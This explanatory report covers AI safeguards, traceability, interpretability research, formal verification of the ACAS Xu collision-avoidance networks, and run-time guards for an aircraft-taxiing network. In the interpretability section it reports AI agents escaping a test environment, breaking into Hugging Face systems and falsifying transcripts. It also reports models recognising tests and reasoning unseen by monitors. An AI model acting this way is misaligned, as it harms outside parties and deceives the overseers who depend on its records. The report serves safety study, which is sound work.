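# Technical safeguards before an AI system is deployed, and their limits when failures are hard to trace

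## Safeguards before deployment, and what it means to trace a failure

A pre-deployment safeguard is a technical measure added before anyone uses a system, to prevent failures or limit the harm they cause. Lawyers and regulators also call such measures *ex ante*. Long before machine learning, makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices separated critical parts from the rest, added backups, tested the product and kept records for investigators. AI developers have adopted the same methods, which work best when an investigator can trace a failure to its cause, because knowing the cause shows what to repair and which other cases the fault affects. Failures are often hard to trace in systems that learn from data.

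An imaginary bank uses a neural network to decide on personal loans. A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters or weights, until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The bank's network takes in forty figures about an applicant and produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates her chance of repaying. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.60. One applicant is refused with a score of 0.57, and she believes the bank has made a mistake.

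### Four families of safeguard

Engineers can build safety into a system's architecture, the way work is divided between its parts. In the bank's system, the network only outputs a score. A separate conventional program controls the payments and rejects any loan above €50,000, so no error in the network can release a larger sum.

A fallback is what a system does when its normal mode fails or is in doubt. It may stop, hand over to a person, or switch to a simpler system. The bank's software passes an application to a loan officer whenever one of the forty figures lies outside the range of the training data. This range check is a run-time monitor, a component that checks a system while it operates and can trigger a fallback. In automated driving, a vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. A driverless vehicle may also receive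 remote assistance, which is advice from a person at another location.

Before launch, the bank tests the network on 20,000 old applications whose outcomes it knows, and counts the errors. The test covers only those applications. A mathematical proof can cover every input within stated limits. For instance, an engineer might prove that a higher income never lowers the score when the other thirty-nine figures stay the same. But the proof establishes only that property, and a network that has it could still judge credit badly.

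A system is auditable if people other than its builders can examine its records, design and behaviour. This depends on an audit trail, a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, versions and interventions. The bank keeps such a record of every decision and opens it to an outside auditor. The record does not help an applicant at the moment of refusal, but it can help people correct errors afterwards.

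### What monitoring after deployment adds

All of these measures rest on situations that the engineers foresaw or had data about. Monitoring after deployment (*ex post*, or post-market monitoring in EU law) means collecting evidence about how a system behaves across many cases in real use, which people then use to decide whether to change the system or withdraw it. A run-time monitor, by contrast, deals with one case within moments.

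Some faults appear only at this stage. The bank may have trained its network on applications from years of steady employment and then face a recession. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. An update can also cause a regression, a fault in behaviour that was previously correct.

Monitoring also has gaps, including a serious one in the loan case. The bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid, because that person had no loan to repay. The repayment figures therefore don't show wrongful refusals, and the bank could detect them only by lending to some of the people its network rejects.

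The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. AISI also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A developer who releases a system with known gaps in testing and counts on monitoring to fill them is therefore relying on a second uncertain method.

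### What a complete log settles about one refusal

Operational traceability is the ability to link an outcome to the inputs, system version and steps that produced it. Suppose the bank has kept everything for the disputed loan: the time, the forty figures, the network's version number (4.2), the score of 0.57, the threshold of 0.60, and the name of the loan officer who confirmed the refusal.

With this record, an auditor can trace many failures to a specific point where the bank can fix them. If the log holds an income of €1,200 a month and the applicant's payslip shows €2,100, somebody swapped two digits. The bank can then correct the decision and search the log, where it may find other entries with the same mistake. The log may also show that the bank was still running version 4.1 a week after it meant to retire it, or that the score was 0.63 and the officer refused the loan anyway.

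Even if every figure and the version are right and the officer followed the rules, the log does not explain why the score was 0.57 rather than 0.63. An auditor also cannot tell from the log whether the same error will recur, because that depends on what inside the network lowered the score and on which other applicants share the relevant features.

An auditor who also has a working copy of version 4.2 can rerun the application, changing one figure at a time. Perhaps the score rises to 0.61 if the applicant has lived at her address for three years instead of one. This result is useful to her and correctly identifies what would have changed this decision, but it does not show that short residence lowers scores in general, because the effect of one figure depends on the other thirty-nine.

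Explainability is the ability to say why a system gave a particular output, not just record that it did. The bank has operational traceability but lacks explainability. Auditability is different from both because it concerns who may examine the records. A bank could keep a perfect log but let nobody see it, or it could give an auditor all its files even though they contain no explanation of the output.

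Development traceability means that engineers building a system can link each requirement to the part of the system that meets it and the test that checks it. In the bank's payment program, for example, a few lines of code enforce the requirement "no loan above €50,000", and a test tries to pay out €50,001. If the program ever pays out too much, an engineer knows which lines to check. Certification of aircraft software relies on such links.

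### Why neural networks resist tracing

Before neural networks, the bank might have used a scorecard, a formula that adds up weighted figures:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Here x₁ to x₄₀ are the applicant's figures, w₁ to w₄₀ are their weights and b is a constant. Anyone can read the weights. A refusal breaks down into forty terms, and the terms that lowered the total most are literally the reason for it.

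In the network, the figures first pass through layers of intermediate units. Each unit j in the first layer computes

hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼ₄₀x₄₀)

and passes the result on to every unit in the next layer. The "max" means that a unit contributes nothing when its sum is negative. Different applicants therefore switch on different sets of units, and a year at the same address may raise one person's score and lower another's. With two intermediate layers of 200 units each, the network has 48,601 parameters, and the score of 0.57 is the joint product of most of them. The bank could log every multiplication on the way to that score. It would then have perfect operational traceability in the formal sense, and a list of numbers that explains nothing to a reader.

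Development traceability is weakened more. Say the bank requires that the network not penalise a gap in employment due to parental leave. In a conventional program, somebody writes a rule for this. In the network, no parameter corresponds to the requirement, because training fitted all 48,601 parameters together to past repayments. The engineers can still test for the penalty, but a failed test does not identify a part they could repair.

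What they can do is retrain. Training repeats one small step many thousands of times:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L(θ) measures the error on a batch of examples, ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Nearly every parameter moves at every step. A correction for parental leave may thus shift the scores of applicants who never took any, which is how regressions arise, and the test results for version 4.2 are no longer evidence about version 4.3. The same arithmetic hides the influence of the training data. No record connects one old loan with one new refusal, because each example nudged almost everything a little. Researchers can estimate such influence, but they cannot read it off.

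A bank can avoid much of this by staying with the scorecard. Developers working with camera images or free text do not have that option, because no formula that simple works well on such data.

### The 2019 guidelines and their substitutes for explanation

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) is an official source for the idea that records and audits can substitute for a missing explanation. It came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a 52-member group that the European Commission set up that year. The draft urged developers to make individual decisions traceable "to the extent possible" to inputs such as data and pre-trained models. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, were not binding, but the EU's AI Act later made logging and monitoring legal duties for some systems.

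In the final text, the group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "black box" systems, it proposed other measures: traceability, auditability, and open communication about what the system can do. It added that, other things being equal, the less oversight humans have over a system, the more extensive its testing and the stricter its governance must be.

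This division of labour is sensible. The substitutes let an outsider rule out whole classes of cause, such as wrong data, wrong version or human override, and they show who is answerable. But they are weak where the explanation is weak, and for the same reason. The bank cannot explain the applicant's score, so it offers traceability, but the operational record stops at the score, and the development record does not link the parental-leave requirement to any part of the network. The bank also offers an audit, but the auditor sees the same log and the same 48,601 numbers. Together, traceability and the audit can establish that the bank followed its own procedure, but not that the refusal was right.

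More testing helps, and for many systems it is the best evidence available. But testing finds a failure only if a tester thinks of the case or the data happen to contain it. Programmers can often see which conditions ordinary code handles badly by reading it, but testers can't tell where to look in a network without readable parts. The group's rule therefore relies most on testing for the systems where testers have the least guidance.

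### How far researchers can trace a model now

The substitutes would matter less if researchers could read the network itself. The field of interpretability attempts this. Most of its recent work concerns large language models, which are much bigger than a bank's scoring network but also consist of units and weights.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one of the leading interpretability teams. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to pursue a full understanding of a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on safety work that can have an effect immediately or within six to eighteen months. A complete account has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith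 et al., December 2025) reported its turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability.

One obstacle to the full account is that some of a network's weights are misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) begin *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* with the hope of reading a network like a computer program. A single unit often contributes to several features, or recognisable properties of the input. Researchers have methods for separating the features, but the links between them still run through a channel with too few dimensions to keep them apart. This produces "interference weights", which are large weights that seem to connect two features but do nothing useful, sometimes because the two never occur together. In the bank, an auditor might find a strong link from "recently moved" to "low score" that never affects any real applicant.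 Turner and colleagues studied such weights in a trained language model with a single layer.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence and that networks are less tangled than they concluded. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. If the hypothesis holds, failures will be much easier to trace, but knowing what each neuron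 responds to still doesn't explain why thousands of them together produced one output.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports both halves of that judgement. Shone and Dunlap also find that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed, while the facts a model has learned are distributed over many neurons. They built methods that help an auditor find hidden behaviour by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with its counterpart in the original. This restores some development traceability, since it shows what an update changed. They also examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model can apparently pass the test for a repair while still containing the fault, which makes it harder to know whether an error will recur.

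Other tools translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, rather than its weights. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models as a pair. One turns an activation into a written description, the other turns the description back into numbers, and training rewards the pair when the numbers match the original. A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry information about the activation. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's internal state, but not its output, indicated that it was treating the situation as a test. Because the training does not directly reward a description for being faithful, these findings needed corroboration, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues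 obtained by independent methods.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how badly an unchecked explanation can go wrong. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis. Several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If the bank's software attached the reason "short time at current address" to the refusal letter, that reason might look equally convincing if the network had never been trained. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against rival hypotheses.

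At the end of 2026, researchers can recover parts of what goes on inside a model but cannot reliably explain why it produced a given output. Demand is still growing for monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. One reason Lindsey gives is a concern that reading a model's written reasoning, an easier method that developers have relied on heavily so far, will become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly reports, based on tests before release, that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

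Incidents are the other source of demand, because developers need to find the root cause afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their confined environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a post on a personal blog, that they had about 1,300 transcripts but no reading of the main model's internals. They could not put new questions to that model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Their position was like that of the bank's auditor, who had a log but no copy of version 4.2. METR also found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed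 better forgeries.

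## A collision-avoidance network with mathematically proved properties

Engineers can prove something about a network's behaviour without understanding how it works internally. They choose a range of inputs, define which outputs would be unacceptable, and use a program called a verifier to check whether any input in the range leads to such an output. If none does, they have proved the property for the whole range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near.

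### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the planned next generation of the collision-avoidance equipment that large commercial aircraft must carry. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks did as well as the table in simulations, and that dividing the work among many small networks made them about as fast as a table lookup.

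Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers picked nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes in the other five quantities and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and four for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, roughly a quarter as many as the imaginary bank's.

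An engineer who disagreed with the table's advice for some situation could look up the entry and change it, but the networks have no entries to change. They also accept every value between the table's grid points, so no finite set of tests can cover every possible input. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues did not consider that enough to rule out faults in the networks.

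### How a verifier searches for a bad output

The units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the same kind as in the bank's network:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The rest of the network's arithmetic is just multiplying by fixed weights and adding.

Engineers check a property by having the verifier search for a violation. One ACAS Xu property concerns an intruder almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, so the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The verifier receives these input ranges, the network's equations, and the condition that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which would make it the network's advice. Any set of numbers that satisfies all of these is a counterexample,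 an encounter in which the network gives the forbidden advice. If none exists, the property holds.

A network without ReLUs would make this easy, because a standard technique called the simplex method solves systems of linear equations and inequalities. The difficulty comes from the bend in each ReLU at zero. A network with one input and two units is enough to show it:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

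Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. The quickest method is to work out the range of each unit's output separately. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that y is at most 2. The bound is too weak because it adds two maxima that never occur together, since the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

The engineer can instead split the problem on the sign of x:

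- If x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds. Splitting is exact because each case is purely linear and the cases together cover every input. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with n units may need 2ⁿ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

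There is a middle way between intervals and splitting. For z between −1 and 1, the output of a ReLU never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

which proves the property without any splitting, because the two lines still depend on x and the x cancels out. The price is some slack. At z = 0 the line allows 0.5 although the unit outputs 0, and over many layers the slack can build up until the bound is useless. The best verifiers today compute line bounds of this kind first and split where the bounds are too loose.

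Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built in 2017, postpones splitting by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that can temporarily disagree. It uses the simplex method to look for values that satisfy the linear equations, and it repairs the disagreements one by one. It splits a unit only after five repairs have failed to resolve that unit's disagreement. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, and a unit whose input can no longer change sign doesn't need a split. Often, splitting about 10% of the units was enough to resolve the rest.

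### What the search found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. Each row below gives the total time for all the networks it covers.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | proved on 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
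| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved on 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out on 1 | – |
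| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated on 1 | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved on 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found violations in 36, and left 5 undecided. General-purpose solvers could not have done this. On eight much simpler questions, each with a four-hour limit, the best of them answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

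The violation of property 8 was a real fault. It confirmed a difference between the network and the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The counterexample gave them an exact input that triggered the fault but, like a failed test, didn't show which part of the network to repair. The proofs about the old version don't apply to a retrained network, so the verifier has to run again.

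The networks can violate Property 2 because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. After an instruction to turn, they may keep scoring a turn well even when the intruder is far away. The team judged this behaviour acceptable, so the property was stricter than it needed to be.

Katz and colleagues also examined whether tiny changes in an input could alter the advice. For one arbitrarily chosen encounter, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find that changing each input by at most 0.05 could alter the advice, and about ten minutes to prove that changes of up to 0.025 could not. A network that passes such a check is locally robust at that point. Most later work on verification concerns this property, because engineers can state it for an image classifier without defining what a cat or a stop sign looks like.

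### What the proofs leave out

The ten properties cover small parts of what the networks do, and six of them concern one network out of 45. The networks may still violate other properties. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a yearly contest between verifiers, which this time included 50 new questions about ACAS Xu networks. Judging by the name of the set, the questions concern monotonicity, meaning that an output should move in only one direction as an input rises. Four verifiers found a violation in all 50. The earlier proofs did not reveal these violations, and it is unclear whether any of them matters for safety because the organisers have not yet published a description of the set.

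The proofs also leave out the aircraft. A network gives advice for a single moment, but a collision depends on a series of advisories, how the aircraft responds to them and what the intruder does. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most verification work on ACAS Xu had examined the networks alone and not the system's main purpose, avoiding collisions. They analysed the full loop of network and aircraft by working backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. They found the early prototype unsafe even under assumptions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. So a system can fail at its main task even when researchers have proved many correct statements about the network inside it.

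A third gap lies between mathematics and computer hardware. Proofs are usually based on real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They trained small image classifiers and used a verifier called MIPVerify to prove them robust on particular images. They then dimmed an image until the verifier could only just complete the proof, took the nearby image closest to being misclassified, and altered its pixels by less than a millionth at a time until rounding errors changed the network's answer, which the verifier had supposedly proved impossible.

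Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. A fast calculation method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those, so whether a proof held could depend on the software library that ran the network. They warn that verifying a slightly wider range than necessary would not guarantee a fix, because the rounding error can be much larger in some networks. Exact arithmetic would solve the problem but would be much slower. Verifiers can also allow for the worst possible rounding, but then the proof holds only for a particular way of running the network. Restricting the network to coarse, evenly spaced numbers also removes the errors.

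Reluplex has the same weakness. It uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on accumulated error do not guarantee a correct result. For ACAS Xu this is probably the least serious of the three gaps, because the errors matter only at the edge of what a verifier can prove, where ordinary encounters seldom fall. The gap is more serious when an attacker can choose the inputs or supply the network.

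The gap remained in 2026. The competition's rules accept counterexamples that break a property only within a small numerical tolerance, and do not penalise a verifier that proved the same property. Of 50 properties tested on an adaptive cruise control, the winning verifier proved 34 and found violations of the other 16, while two other verifiers each found 17 violations. At least one property therefore counted as both proved and violated.

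### How large a network researchers can verify now

Verifiers have become much faster on the original problem. The competition uses 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, slightly more than Katz and colleagues tested, and allows 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. One of them, PyRAT, finished each of the first 45 in under three seconds. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of more than two and a half hours per proof of property 1.

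The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network. Each property requires the classification of a particular photograph to stay the same under small changes to its pixels, in some cases to one pixel and in others to all 150,528 pixel values. The results are impressive for a network some ten thousand times larger than one from ACAS Xu, but they cover only small changes to a few photographs, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters.

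The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A network is easier to verify when it has few inputs, when the inputs vary little, or when its developers trained it with verification in mind. The competition included image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of them built on transformers, the design behind today's language models. The best verifiers settled 20 of 21 questions about these generators, but each network had only five inputs. Transformers with about 70,000 parameters were hard to verify when they took whole images as input, even though the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set of questions, had made them unusually shallow and narrow and allowed each pixel value to change by only one step out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another verifier, ACT, returned proofs for all 200, but the set contains almost no false properties that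 could expose a faulty proof, and the judges penalised ten of ACT's answers in other parts of the competition.

Training a network for provability also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers of small colour photographs, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in colour values. One of these networks classified 57% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 35%. With a limit of 2 steps, a similar network classified 84% correctly, and robustness could be proved for 66%. α,β-CROWN still left about 5% of 60,000 questions about networks trained this way undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

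Other researchers are extending the older methods. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. No network in the competition comes close to a modern language model. The only language benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which sort sentences after a separate language model has turned them into lists of numbers. The verifier checks only the classifiers, not the language model that produced the numbers.

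### A verifier written with AI

AI has changed how people build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which took second place in the competition, in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It scored 2,279 points, against 2,344 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which several universities developed over years of research. The judges penalised none of Vibecheck's answers, one of the winner's, and 94 from the verifier in fourth place. An older Stony Brook program, nnenum, came eleventh, although it entered only about half as many categories.

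So far this has sped up the development of new tools, but it has not produced proofs about larger networks. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and it solved fewer cases than α,β-CROWN on VGGNet16 and the small transformers. Better programming can make the exponential worst case rarer in practice, but it can't remove it.

It also makes it more important to know whether a verifier's results can be trusted. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once on that input, but a bare answer of "proved" gives them nothing to check, and verifiers have bugs like other software. The competition's organisers eventually want every verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. It would then hardly matter whether a person or an AI system had written the verifier or found the proof, though people would still have to decide what the property should be.

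### Proof as a condition for use

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for far more capable systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that above a certain level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety quantitatively, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, co-wrote the paper with sixteen others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

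Their case starts from the weakness of testing. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a developer could even hide a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. Test results also carry over to real use only if conditions stay similar, which is a doubtful assumption for a powerful system that changes its own surroundings. And a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. A proof that covers all inputs removes this last problem because it holds whether or not an input looks like a test. It also does not require anyone to trace or explain the system's reasoning, which makes it attractive for networks that are hard to explain.

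Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows, in a form others can audit, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The result may be a strict proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. In Bak and Tran's work, the world model describes how two aircraft move, and the specification is that they never collide.

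The main objection is that a system with a flawless proof can still be dangerous if the world model omits something important or the specification permits something harmful. ACAS Xu had both problems on a small scale. Property 2 was a badly chosen specification, and the world model was incomplete because it assumed that an intruder only flies straight. These problems arose even though ACAS Xu needs only a handful of measured quantities and everybody agrees on what a collision is. For an AI system that writes software or gives medical advice, somebody would have to define "harm" and "cause" in mathematical terms.

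Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult and offer several ways to reduce the danger. Developers can use many specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, so that less depends on any single wording. They can also define harm separately for each area of use. The world model can include uncertainty, even where nobody can assign probabilities, and should be cautious, including more possible effects than will really occur. For aircraft, the model could allow the intruder every physically possible manoeuvre. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that testing has its own strong assumptions, notably that the test cases resemble real use.

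This is a good answer for aircraft, because physics limits what an intruder can do. Even there it has a drawback: a very cautious model may include encounters that no advice could resolve, and the proof will then fail for a system that is safe in practice. No comparable limit is known for a system that acts through language. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that are relevant to safety, and the objection casts doubt on whether anyone can build such a model. Proof before use is thus a realistic demand for small components with a few measured inputs and an agreed definition of failure. If a network is too complex for such a proof, engineers can guard it with a conventional controller while it runs.

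## An aircraft-taxiing network guarded by a conventional controller

A network that guides an aircraft by camera is hard to verify mathematically because its input is a whole image. With run-time assurance, engineers instead leave the network unverified and add simpler software, which they can verify, to intervene before an error becomes dangerous. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) demonstrates this method on an experimental taxiing system.

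### The network and its guard

Boeing developed the system, TaxiNet, for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the network receives images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, it estimates the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's). A hand-written program turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Even a flawless steering program can miss this target, because it cannot detect errors in the network's estimates.

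A team at Berkeley tested an early version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator without knowing which images Boeing had used for training. They varied the starting position, the heading and the time of day, let the network steer for 30 seconds at a time, and diagnosed the causes of several kinds of failure.

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, built the guard with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains its design. The guard sends one of three commands (normal, slow or halt) and never takes over the steering. It has to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily.

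The guard needs its own estimate of the aircraft's sideways position. Its main source is a monitor that adds up velocity readings from GPS. Small errors also add up, so a constant error of 0.1 m/s would grow to 6 m within a minute. A second monitor therefore uses conventional edge detection to look for the centreline in camera images, and its results reset the GPS estimate. If both are unavailable, a third monitor adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. This works only briefly, because a constant error of 0.01 m/s² would become ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 m after a minute.

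A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data. The guard uses the result to decide when the aircraft can return to normal speed after an intervention.

A selector continually picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. Another program, the contingency manager, predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to slow down or halt if that point is too far from the centreline. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs meet those specifications.

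The team deliberately tested the guard with badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and had to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another had learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases the guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs and gives no rate of missed errors or false alarms, so the tests show that the design can catch a gross fault its builders planted, but not how reliably it would catch others.

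### The Simplex pattern

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting a list is a simple example. Suppose a company wants to use a fast new sorting program that it doesn't trust. It can check each result by confirming that every item is in order with the next and that no item has been lost or added. If the check fails, the company sorts the original list again with a slow program that it has proved correct. The final list is right no matter who wrote the fast program, and the worst outcome is a delay.

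The pattern has four parts: an untrusted component that performs well, a trusted fallback, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the component and the fallback. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, turns the pattern into requirements for unmanned aircraft. It allows the untrusted component to be almost anything not developed to accepted aviation rules, including a neural network or an off-the-shelf product.

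The untrusted component can even be a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A guard called Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS worked without identifying why the pilot had stopped responding, just as the taxiing guard can work without identifying why a network misreads an image.

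This independence also makes updates easier. Engineers have to repeat a proof about a network whenever they retrain it, but a proof about the guard remains valid because it makes no assumptions about the network. If the guard works, a regression in the network would lead to more interruptions instead of an accident. ASTM warns designers not to use a guard to make up for a poor component.

TaxiNet's guard has an unusually simple fallback because it can only brake. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines a fuller version that Collins later built for collision avoidance. A network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around the other aircraft, and the guard predicts where both routes would lead and selects one. The team's tests again included a deliberately defective network.

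### When the guard has to act

The switch must happen while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A state is safe only if the system can stay within its limits from then on.

ASTM's standard therefore uses two boundaries. The outer one marks the limit of acceptable behaviour, and crossing it means the guard has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers the fallback. The gap between them has to cover everything that can happen before the fallback takes full effect.

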